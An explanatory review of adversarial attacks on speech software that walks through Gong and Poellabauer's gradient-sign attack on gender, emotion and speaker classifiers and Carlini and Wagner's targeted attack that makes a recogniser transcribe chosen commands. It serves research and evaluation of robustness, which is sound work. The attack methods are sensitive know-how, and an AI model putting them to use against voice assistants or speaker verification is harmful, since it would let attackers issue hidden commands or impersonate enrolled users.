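# Adversarial examples against speech systems, and whether speaker-hiding representations withstand attack

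## What do speech systems extract from a recording, and what does attacking them mean?

Speech software takes a recording and computes the words spoken, the speaker's identity, or a trait such as gender or emotion. An adversarial example against such software is a recording that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the software makes a mistake but a listener notices little or no change. Research on adversarial examples began with images in 2013 and reached speech a few years later. Other researchers have tried to train speech software to discard the speaker's identity, so that a phone could send a cloud service enough information to transcribe a sentence without sending a recognisable voice. They also call their method "adversarial", which can cause confusion.

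Anyone who wants to rely on a speaker-hiding system of this kind needs to know whether an attacker who obtains its internal data can still recognise the speaker, and whether the system withstands adversarial examples. These two questions need different experiments.

### From sound to a representation

A computer stores a recording as a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) presents an attack that makes a speech system transcribe a recording as a sentence the attacker chose. The paper uses 16,000 samples per second, each a signed 16-bit integer, so ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 numbers that an attacker can adjust.

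Most systems first cut the samples into short overlapping frames and measure the energy of each frame in a set of frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which divides low frequencies more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. OpenAI's Whisper, a recogniser (a speech-to-text system) described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and computes 80 bands for each. Older systems keep fewer numbers per frame. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018), which presented the first attack on classifiers of gender, emotion and speaker, gives 13 to 39 numbers as typical for a frame of 20 to 40 milliseconds. At 8,000 samples per second, that frame held 160 to 320 samples, so the conversion loses information and cannot be reversed exactly.

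An encoder, a neural network of many layers, then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, called the representation, and passes it to later stages. Whisper's encoder halves the frame rate, producing 50 vectors per second. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about three words per second for conversational speech. That works out to about seventeen vectors per word, which leaves a lot of room for information other than the words.

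The components after the encoder depend on the task. A speech recogniser has a decoder that outputs text. For a paralinguistic task, which infers a property from how someone speaks rather than from the words, a classifier can take the average of the encoder's vectors as input. Speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, condenses each recording into a single vector and compares the two. Most audio language models use a projector to map the encoder's vectors into the input space of a text model. Some recent designs remove most of this pipeline. The model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) keeps only a light convolutional stage between the mel spectrogram and the language model, so it has no full encoder from whose output speaker information could be removed.

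An encoder trained only to transcribe speech still keeps other information about the recording. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as whispered, happy and sad. It trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on each layer of Whisper's encoder and tested it on new speakers. The probe identified the style correctly about 51% of the time at the first layer and 83% at the last, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The style could be identified almost as accurately from the internal representations of Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model (78 to 80%), but the model was right only 19.7% of the time when asked to describe the tone. A system's description of a speaker is therefore a poor guide to what its representation contains.

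The final layers of speech encoders also retain information about who is speaking. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify 20 Mandarin speakers from the final layers of four encoders. The classifiers were 92.0% accurate on Whisper and about 95% accurate on WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which learn from speech without transcripts. Twenty speakers is an easy test, though. With 98 speakers, accuracy on WavLM fell from about 97% in the early layers to about 76% in the last ones, so the later layers do remove some information about the speaker.

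The same experiments show that software can use speaker information that listeners miss. A classifier picked the right one of 98 speakers 42.8% of the time using only the band between 16 and 20 kHz. When listeners compared two recordings of the same speaker, filtered to 12 to 20 kHz, they rated the similarity at 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the 2.29 they gave to unfiltered pairs of different speakers. Adversarial examples depend on a similar difference between models and listeners, because they must change the model's output without noticeably changing what people hear.

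### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images and gave it a mathematical form that carries over to sound. Let x be the recording, f the model, and δ the perturbation, the signal that the attacker adds. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

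A targeted attack forces one output t of the attacker's choosing:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

The bars denote a measure of size, usually the largest single change or the square root of the summed squares. Neural networks are too irregular to find the true minimum, so attackers either approximate it or limit the size of δ and search for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. A successful attack proves that a small perturbation exists, but any defence that survives an attack may still be vulnerable, because the search may have missed such a perturbation.

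Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for a classifier with two labels, but they differ greatly for a speech recogniser. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack would count as successful if it only made the recogniser misspell "test sentence", which would be of little use to an attacker. In speaker verification, the dangerous attack is the targeted one, which *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) defines as making the system accept a stranger as a specific enrolled person.

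Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each sample of the recording to increase the error most. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and must either use trial and error against the live system or compute the perturbation on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the target model.

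Szegedy and colleagues already found transfer in networks that classify handwritten digits. Perturbations computed on one network made it misclassify 100% of the images, but made a smaller network misclassify only 20.3%. Random noise about one and a half times as strong caused the smaller network no errors, so the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size.

### How loud is a perturbation?

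Speech researchers state the size of a perturbation in decibels relative to the speech. One common form, used in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic, so every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. A perturbation at −20 dB relative to the speech has a tenth of its amplitude, and one at −40 dB has a hundredth. A signal-to-noise ratio reverses the sign, so a ratio of 20 dB means the perturbation is at −20 dB. As an example of current practice, *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests recognisers at ratios from 17 to 37 dB, where the perturbation has between about a seventh and a seventieth of the speech's amplitude.

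Figures from different papers are not always comparable. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, whereas the formula above uses total energy, so a single sharp click scores badly on their measure but well on the one above. Neither measures audibility, since a faint hiss that is inaudible during a vowel can be clearly audible in a pause, so the better studies also run listening tests.

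### Hidden commands and Houdini

The first attacks on speech software used sounds that people would not mistake for ordinary recordings. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya and colleagues produced audio that phones recognised as speech but people heard as noise. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues converted a spoken command into the spectral features that a recogniser uses and then back into sound, which removes much of what a human listener relies on. They adjusted the settings until a phone still recognised the command but a person could not understand it. Phones recognised the garbled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials, while paid listeners understood it 22% of the time, compared with 89% for the clean version. The method did not work reliably for every command. Listeners understood 94% of the garbled versions of "Call 911", while phones recognised only 40%.

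A bystander would still notice a command that sounds like a burst of strange noise. Gong and Poellabauer do not count such commands as adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they do not resemble legitimate speech.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, started from real recordings instead. A recogniser's errors are counted in whole words, and that count has no useful gradient. Houdini multiplies the error by a smooth term that depends on how the model scores the correct transcript against the one it produced, which gives an attacker a gradient to follow. At the smallest distortion they tried, the recogniser made 2.3 times as many word errors as under an attack on its ordinary training objective. About 100 listeners could tell the altered clips from the originals 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Altered clips played to an Android phone were also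 garbled by Google Voice, whose model the researchers had no access to.

Making a system output a chosen phrase was harder. Houdini could push a transcript towards a phrase that sounded similar, but even then the result tended only to approximate the target. For example, a clip about "saint Francis Xavier", aimed at "saint frenzier", was transcribed as "saint fredstus savia". So by mid-2017 nobody could make an ordinary recording transcribe as an arbitrary sentence, and according to Gong and Poellabauer, nobody had attacked paralinguistic systems.

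### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Besides the adversarial example, the word names two ways of training a model. One is robustness training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast as a contest over the input:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer, L for the error, and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner step attacks the current model, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the error under that attack. Papers usually call this "adversarial training".

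They use the same two words for speaker-adversarial training, where the opponent is a classifier that reads the encoder's output and tries to name the speaker. The classifier learns to lower its own error, L_speaker. The encoder and the decoder learn to minimise

L_words − α · L_speaker

so that the encoder gains when transcription improves and when the classifier fails; α sets how much the second goal weighs. The usual device comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). A gradient reversal layer between encoder and classifier leaves the vectors unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. A step that would have helped the classifier becomes a step that hinders it.

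The two objectives have little in common. Speaker-adversarial training never perturbs the recording and does not reward an encoder for keeping its output stable when the input changes slightly, while robustness training does not reward discarding identity. An encoder with fewer speaker cues might still be harder or easier to attack, but finding out would require attacking such an encoder.

### Measuring words and speakers

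The word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with the correct one:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

If someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn the chicken light up", it has dropped one word, replaced one and added one. Three errors over the five words spoken give an error rate of 60%. An untargeted attacker wants to raise this rate, while the designer of a speaker-hiding system wants to keep it low, because a representation that hides the speaker by destroying the words is useless.

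Two tests measure speaker recognition. One is closed-set accuracy, the share of utterances that a classifier assigns to the right speaker when its training data included every speaker. Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of speakers, so 5% accuracy is no better than chance with 20 speakers but more than ten times chance with 251.

Speaker verification deals with people who may be new to the system. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, a report on a competition in disguising voices, describe the usual procedure. The attacker holds enrolment utterances, recordings whose speaker is known, and compares them with trial utterances, whose speaker is not. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the attacker declares "same speaker" above some threshold. Suppose ten pairs from the same speaker score

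0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.57, 0.48, 0.35

and ten pairs from different speakers score

0.66, 0.59, 0.51, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.25, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05.

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected | Different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.55, both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. If a representation hid the speaker perfectly, the two lists would look alike and no threshold would do better than 50%. An EER of 0% means the attacker judges every pair correctly, so a higher EER is better for privacy. *Listen to the Features* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the challenge still scores privacy by EER and the words by WER.

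An EER is easily misread as the chance of escaping recognition. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) tested their attacker on 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. At an EER of 20%, an attacker would correctly accept about 800 of the same-speaker pairs but also wrongly accept about 4,130 of the others, so only about one accepted pair in six would be right. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) argue that the EER can still exaggerate protection, because a real attacker may tolerate more false alarms in order to miss fewer genuine matches. They also stress that the EER depends on the verification software. A value near 50% may mean that the voice is well hidden or that the attacker's software is bad.

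For speaker-hiding representations, the difference between closed-set accuracy and verification matters most. An encoder trained against a classifier on just two people, Anna and Ben, who differ only in pitch, learns to remove pitch. The classifier can then only guess, so closed-set accuracy suggests complete success. But the encoder was not trained to remove differences in vocal tract shape, so a verification system can still separate, without error, two strangers who have the same pitch but differently shaped vocal tracts. Real training sets hold hundreds of speakers and many more cues, but fooling a classifier on the people it knows still does not show that the encoder will hide strangers' identities. The two measures diverged in the 2019 experiments of Srivastava and colleagues.

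## How did Gong and Poellabauer fool classifiers of gender, emotion and speaker?

Gong and Poellabauer's attack adds computed noise to a recording, which makes a neural network misjudge the speaker's gender, whether they are angry or sad, or which of four known people is talking. The attack changes the audio samples directly, whereas earlier attacks changed the features that speech software computes from a recording.

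### Why change the samples?

The closest precedent was a 2017 attack on speech recognition by Iter, Huang and Jermann. They extracted mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of each frame's spectrum, perturbed those, and rebuilt a recording from the result. Extracting MFCCs discards detail, so the rebuilt recording differs from the original even if nobody has touched the features. A listener hears both changes together:

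total change = change from rebuilding + adversarial change

Gong and Poellabauer argue that rebuilding the audio can by itself change the sound more than the adversarial perturbation does. They also compared spectrograms, which plot a recording's energy by time and frequency, and found that the earlier attack greatly obscured the voice while theirs barely changed it.

Their other reason is that a small change to the features can require a large change to the sound, because most features do not rise and fall in proportion to the sound wave. For example, doubling the amplitude of a frame shifts a logarithmic energy feature by the same amount whether the frame is loud or quiet. This means adding only 0.001 to a near-silent frame with amplitude 0.001, but 0.3 to a loud frame with amplitude 0.3, which anyone would hear. An attacker who minimises the change to the features therefore may not minimise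 the change a listener hears.

To perturb samples directly, the attacker needs a network that takes samples as input, so that the gradient reaches the waveform. Gong and Poellabauer's network, which they call WaveRNN, uses a design that Trigeorgis and colleagues published in 2016 and that had become a standard baseline for paralinguistic tasks. It cuts the recording into 40-millisecond frames, passes each through eight convolutional layers, and feeds the results in order into a recurrent layer, which updates a running summary of the recording after every frame.

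### The fast gradient sign method

The perturbation comes from a formula that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the recording, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters and L its error. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each sample in the recording, the rate at which the error would grow if that sample increased. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, and ε sets the size of the change. Every sample with a non-zero gradient therefore moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

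Suppose a recording has just three samples, and the gradient is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05. The formula moves the samples by +ε, −ε and +ε, so the error rises by about ε · (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.45ε. If the error is roughly linear over such a small change, no other perturbation with the same limit per sample raises it more. Random signs usually raise it much less because the contributions partly cancel. With +ε, +ε and −ε, for example, the error rises by only about 0.15ε.

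In a long recording these small contributions add up. Consider one neuron that takes the whole clip as input, with a weight for each sample. Its activation is wᵀx, the sum of each sample times its weight, and the perturbation changes it by wᵀδ. To push the activation up, the attacker gives each sample the sign of its weight, so that

change in activation = ε · wᵀ sign(w) = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

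where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of samples. Gong and Poellabauer call this the accumulation effect; the derivation is Goodfellow and colleagues'. A six-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has n = 96,000. If the samples are scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02 and the average weight is 0.001, the activation moves by 0.02 × 0.001 × 96,000 = 1.92, although no sample has moved by more than 2% of its range. If the weights are all of similar size, random noise of ±0.02 typically moves the activation by about ε · m · √n, or 0.006, which is 310 times less.

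The formula overstates how vulnerable longer recordings are, because m shrinks as n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) notes that engineers initialise a neuron's weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is its number of inputs. The effect then grows with √n, so a clip of 96,000 samples is about four times as vulnerable as one of 6,000, rather than the sixteen times the formula gives with m fixed. The paper proves this for a broad class of untrained networks, including stacks of convolutional layers, and finds experimentally that the growth persists after training unless strong regularisation suppresses it. WaveRNN needs the result for many layers because each filter in its first layer covers only 40 samples, so the effect has to build up from layer to layer.

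Researchers disagree about whether this near-linear behaviour explains adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that image networks behave less linearly along the direction of the gradient sign than along a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term predicted most of the damage in their experiments. The attack works on many models either way, but it is weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns researchers never to rely on it alone when testing a defence, and Carlini and Wagner found single-step attacks inadequate for making a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

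### The vanishing gradient and the substitute network

Gong and Poellabauer ran into trouble when they computed the gradient on WaveRNN. A simple recurrent layer updates its state s at each step t by

s_t = tanh(U·x_t + W·s_{t−1})

where x_t is the input at that step, U and W are weight matrices, and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The predicted label depends only on the last state, s_n. To find how an early input x_i affects the error, the chain rule multiplies one factor for every step in between:

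∂L/∂x_i = ∂L/∂s_n · ∂s_n/∂s_{n−1} · … · ∂s_{i+1}/∂s_i · ∂s_i/∂x_i

The slope of tanh is at most 1 and usually less, so the product tends to shrink. A six-second clip has 150 frames. If every step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, about 0.3% of it would remain 56 frames before the end, and less than a millionth at the first frame.

In a trained WaveRNN, the gradient was close to zero for the first 3.75 seconds (60,000 of the 96,000 samples), even though the network's recurrent layer was a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which is designed to retain information over many steps.

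This measurement is better evidence than the proof Gong and Poellabauer give with it. They argue that the product must approach zero because the slope of tanh, and therefore every factor, is at most 1. But each factor also contains the matrix W, which can be large enough to outweigh the slope. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) had already shown, in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, that with tanh the gradient must vanish if the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1 in absolute value, but may explode if it is above 1. So Gong and Poellabauer were wrong to believe that the vanishing gradient is inherent in recurrent networks. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) had already presented successful attacks that compute gradients through a recurrent network. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) later found, in *A systematic evaluation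 of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, that all seven attacks they tried, five of them white-box, worked on emotion classifiers with LSTM layers.

It is also unclear why a small gradient should stop this method. The sign function ignores size, so a gradient of 0.0000001 moves a sample just as far as a gradient of 10. Only a gradient of exactly zero, such as one too small for the computer to represent, leaves the sample unchanged. A more likely difficulty is that a tiny gradient poorly predicts the effect of a step of 0.02. Pascanu and colleagues note that when the factors vanish, the final state no longer depends on small changes to the early one, so very small perturbations to the early part of the clip may have little effect on WaveRNN's output, though larger ones could still affect it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False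 Sense of Security*, list vanishing gradients among the ways a model can appear to resist attack while remaining vulnerable, and they broke several defences that relied on unusable gradients.

To avoid sending the gradient back through WaveRNN's 150 recurrent steps, Gong and Poellabauer used a second network, WaveCNN. It starts with the same eight convolutional layers, but replaces the recurrent layer by joining the outputs for all frames and passing them through six more convolutional layers. They computed every perturbation on WaveCNN and then tried the altered recordings on both networks. This makes the experiment a white-box attack on WaveCNN and a test of whether the perturbations transfer to WaveRNN. Gong and Poellabauer suggest that the perturbations carried over because the networks have similar first layers. The networks also learned from the same data, so the result is weak evidence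 about whether the attack would work on a system whose design and training data the attacker does not know.

### The experiment

The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by five male and five female speakers, who performed scripted and improvised dialogues in pairs. Utterances last 4.46 seconds on average. Gong and Poellabauer cut or padded each one to six seconds and scaled the samples to the range from 0 to 1. They set three tasks:

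- Gender recognition used the whole collection, 5,239 utterances by men and 4,800 by women.
- Emotion recognition used 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad utterances and left out every other emotion.
- Speaker recognition used 3,630 utterances by four of the ten speakers, two men and two women.

They trained both networks separately for each task, using 75% of the recordings for training, 5% for validation and 20% for testing. They applied the gradient step twice to make the adversarial examples. All the attacks were untargeted.

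| Task | ε | WaveRNN error, before and after | WaveCNN error, before and after | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.020 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% | 50% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% | 50% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% | 75% |

The rows use different perturbation sizes, so the tasks cannot be ranked directly from them. At an equal size, emotion recognition was more fragile than gender recognition, the other two-label task. With ε = 0.02, WaveRNN misjudged 51% of the emotions but 31% of the genders, although its error rates before the attack were similar. Accuracy on clean recordings is evidently a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

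WaveCNN's error rate climbed steadily as ε increased, while WaveRNN's hardly moved until ε passed a certain level, then rose steeply. In the gender task, WaveRNN's error rate also dipped and rose again. Gong and Poellabauer attribute the dip to the perturbation happening to land somewhere less damaging.

### How loud was the perturbation?

An ε of 0.02 means little to anyone who thinks in decibels, and converting it requires some assumptions. Suppose that silence sits at 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 and that the loudest peaks of the speech just reach the ends. The speech then swings by up to 0.5 in either direction and the perturbation by 0.02:

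20 · log₁₀(0.02 / 0.5) ≈ −28 dB

After one step, the perturbation therefore peaks at about 28 dB below the speech, or a twenty-fifth of its amplitude. The attack took two steps, and a sample that moves the same way both times ends up 0.04 from where it began, which gives about −22 dB. The usual multi-step version of the method, as Facchinetti and colleagues describe it, clips the result after each step so that no sample moves more than ε from its original value. If Gong and Poellabauer did not clip, the true figure is between −28 and −22 dB. If a recording does not fill the whole range, the perturbation is even louder relative to the speech.

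Comparing peaks also makes this kind of attack seem quieter than it is. Speech reaches its peaks only occasionally, while the fast gradient sign method moves every affected sample by the full ε. If the average (root-mean-square) level of the speech is a fifth of its peak, which is plausible, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 14 dB after one step and could fall as low as 8 dB after two. *TransferBreaker*, the 2026 work on attacking recognisers, uses ratios from 17 to 37 dB, so these perturbations are loud by current standards. On a 16-bit scale, 0.02 is about 1,300 times the smallest possible change to a sample. Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known image example changed each pixel by about the smallest amount possible on an 8-bit scale.

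People can hear a perturbation like this, especially in pauses, and the average utterance in this experiment includes about a second and a half of padding. Gong and Poellabauer report that the voice sounds unchanged apart from ordinary-sounding noise, and that people can easily recognise the emotion. The noise covers a broad range of frequencies, so a simple filter would not easily remove it.

Gong and Poellabauer's description of the sound is of an emotion example at ε = 0.02. For speaker recognition, the attack in the table used ε = 0.032, about 4 dB louder. It is unknown whether people could still tell the four speakers apart at that level, but it seems likely for voices as different as those of two men and two women. If Gong and Poellabauer's impression holds for other listeners, the recordings count as adversarial examples in the sense that a person's judgement stays the same while the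 model's output changes. They do not meet the stricter standard that a listener should notice nothing.

### Would ordinary noise have done the same?

Gong and Poellabauer present the results as evidence that the gradient exposed a weakness in WaveCNN that WaveRNN shares. However, both networks learned from clean studio recordings and may simply have failed on noisy ones. Adding white noise at the same level and counting the errors would help test this, but Gong and Poellabauer report no error rates for such noise.

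WaveRNN's error rate rose by more than WaveCNN's in all three tasks, even though the attacker had computed the perturbations on WaveCNN, which gives some reason for suspicion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that transferred attacks succeed less often than white-box ones, and Athalye and colleagues treat the reverse as a sign that something is wrong with the white-box attack. Both comparisons are between two attacks on the same model, so Gong and Poellabauer's result does not break the rule. WaveRNN may just be the more fragile network, but in that case it could be fragile to noise of any kind.

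The reported error rates also never rise much above guessing. At ε = 0.02, Gong and Poellabauer describe both networks as close to random guessing on emotions, with WaveCNN wrong 46.5% of the time and WaveRNN 51%. An attack can exceed the 50% and 75% that they call the upper bounds for two and four labels, because an attacker who knows the right answer and can steer the model away from it should be able to make it wrong nearly every time. Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple classifier that separates handwritten threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99% with a single gradient step. An error rate near 50% on two equally common labels would be expected if the perturbation had drowned out the useful information, for example if the network gave every noisy clip the same label. It could also come from a gradient step so long that the gradient no longer pointed in a useful direction,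 in which case a better attack would have caused more errors.

Theory supports Gong and Poellabauer's attack on WaveCNN, because it suggests that white noise at 0.02 would have fooled the network on few clips. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary between two labels is not too curved, random noise has to be about √n times as large as the smallest effective perturbation to change the label, where n is the number of samples. For 96,000 samples that is a factor of 310, or about 50 dB. White noise at 0.02 should therefore fool a network only on clips where a well-aimed perturbation of about 0.00006 would also work. WaveCNN's error rate grew gradually with ε, which suggests that few clips were that close to the boundary. The same reasoning does not help with WaveRNN, because nobody aimed a perturbation at it directly.

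Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018) found contrary evidence with a similar classifier. In *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, they added recordings of a café, a meeting and a station to IEMOCAP utterances, without computing any gradient. At the highest noise setting, the error rate of their LSTM emotion classifier rose from 43.59% to 66.87%, although five listeners could not tell 96% of the altered clips they heard from the originals. The classifier was barely better than guessing even without added noise, it worked on computed features rather than samples, and station noise has more structure than white noise. Even so, the experiment shows that a recurrent emotion classifier can fail badly on noise not designed to fool it.

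Gong and Poellabauer set out to attack WaveRNN, and its results are the most dramatic in the paper. They show that added noise can triple the network's error rate on emotions at a level where, according to Gong and Poellabauer, people still recognise the emotion, but not that the computed shape of the noise was responsible or that an adversarial pattern transferred from one network to the other. The evidence that the shape mattered is stronger for WaveCNN, because the attack used that network's own gradients and the theory predicts that white noise should do much less. Testing both networks on white noise at each value of ε would have settled the question with little extra work.

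### Ten familiar voices

Gong and Poellabauer deliberately simplified two of the tasks, arguing that an attack means more when the model performs well beforehand and that accuracy is a fair measure when classes are the same size. Even so, the networks were not especially good. WaveRNN identified the correct speaker out of four only 69% of the time, whereas the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained on modern encoders were right more than 90% of the time with 20 speakers. Telling anger from sadness is also much easier than the usual IEMOCAP test, which has four emotion classes, including neutral speech.

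A more serious weakness is that Gong and Poellabauer report dividing the recordings 75/5/20 but do not say whether they kept the people in the test set out of training. Speaker recognition needs the same people in both sets, since the network can only identify people whose voices it was trained on. But a gender classifier trained on all ten voices could memorise which five belong to men, and would then be recognising individuals rather than gender.

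Emotion classifiers also score higher when the test speakers appear in the training data. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) compared ways of dividing IEMOCAP and found that audio-based systems score higher with random splits than with splits by speaker. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) surveys published results and lists several methods under both kinds of split. The methods' accuracy is about 6.5 to 7 percentage points lower when the test speakers are new. The standard remedy, described in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), is to train on three of IEMOCAP's five recording sessions, tune on the fourth, test on the fifth, and rotate. Each session has its own two speakers, so the test speakers never appear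 in the training or tuning data.

Familiar voices cannot account for the increase in errors, because the error rates before and after the attack come from the same networks and the same test recordings. But the increase might be larger or smaller for unfamiliar speakers. The networks may have relied on quirks of the ten voices, and noise might disrupt those cues more or less easily than the cues a classifier needs for voices that were not in its training data.

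The speaker task is also much easier to attack than the system in the paper's opening example, where an impostor adds a small perturbation and a speaker verification system lets them in. That would be a targeted attack on a system that has to reject strangers. Gong and Poellabauer tested only whether a network choosing among four speakers would pick any of the three wrong ones.

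## How did Carlini and Wagner make a recording transcribe as any chosen sentence?

Carlini and Wagner wanted to alter any recording slightly so that a speech recogniser would transcribe it as an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. This was harder than Gong and Poellabauer's goal of pushing a classifier towards a wrong label out of a handful. In an example they put online, Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribes the original clip as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the altered clip as "okay google, browse to evil.com". DeepSpeech follows a research design by Baidu, and Mozilla has since discontinued it.

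### Why a sentence is a harder target than a label

A gender classifier outputs a probability for each label, so an attacker who wants "female" can follow the gradient that increases that probability. DeepSpeech outputs probabilities for symbols rather than whole sentences. It divides a recording into 50 frames per second and outputs, for each frame, a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a special blank. One second of audio therefore allows 28⁵⁰, or about 10⁷², symbol sequences.

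The attacker also doesn't know which frame should carry which letter. A sentence of 20 letters can spread over the 150 frames of a three-second clip in a huge number of ways, some much easier to produce from the existing sound than others. Engineers face the same problem when they train a recogniser, because transcripts give the words without their timing. Hannun explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017) that a fixed rule such as ten frames per character fails because people speak at different speeds, and that marking the position of every letter by hand takes too long.

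### The CTC loss

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles the missing timing by adding up the probabilities of every alignment that produces the transcript. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn an alignment into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Double letters need a blank between them, or "hello" would become "helo".

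The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments. Suppose a recording has only two frames, and the only possible symbols are "a" and the blank. The symbol "a" has probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, so the blank has 0.4 and 0.7.

| First frame | Second frame | Probability | Text |
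|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | a |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | nothing |

The phrase "a" has probability 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.72. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that number:

CTC loss = −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33

If a perturbation raises the probability of "a" in the second frame from 0.3 to 0.4, the phrase's probability rises to 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.27, even though the transcript stays the same. An attacker can therefore keep lowering the loss in steps that are each too small to change a letter.

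Real speech has too many alignments to list one by one. Hannun estimates about 10⁴⁰ for 100 frames (two seconds) and 50 characters. The practical method merges alignments that have produced the same text by the same frame. In the example, after one frame the recogniser has written either nothing (0.4) or "a" (0.6). An "a" in the second frame produces the text "a" in both cases, with probability (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.30. A blank in the second frame produces it only if the first frame was "a", with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The total is 0.72, as before. For 100 frames and 50 characters, this method takes about 10,000 small sums, and the attacker can compute a gradient through all of them.

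The logarithm in the loss helps the attacker because the target sentence starts out extremely improbable. Raising its probability tenfold lowers the loss by 2.3, whether the probability goes from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ or from 0.01 to 0.1. Houdini, the earlier attack by Cisse and colleagues, multiplies its gradient by exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the model's scores for the target transcript and the current one. At a difference of 10, that factor is about 2 × 10⁻²². Such a small factor may partly explain why Houdini came close only to targets that sounded like the original, although neither paper tests this.

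### Greedy and beam-search decoding

Finding the phrase with the highest total probability would mean searching all phrases, so recognisers use one of two shortcuts. Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame and collapses the result. This is fast but can miss the most likely phrase. If the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4 in both of two frames, greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing, which has probability 0.36. The phrase "a" has three alignments, whose probabilities add up to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64.

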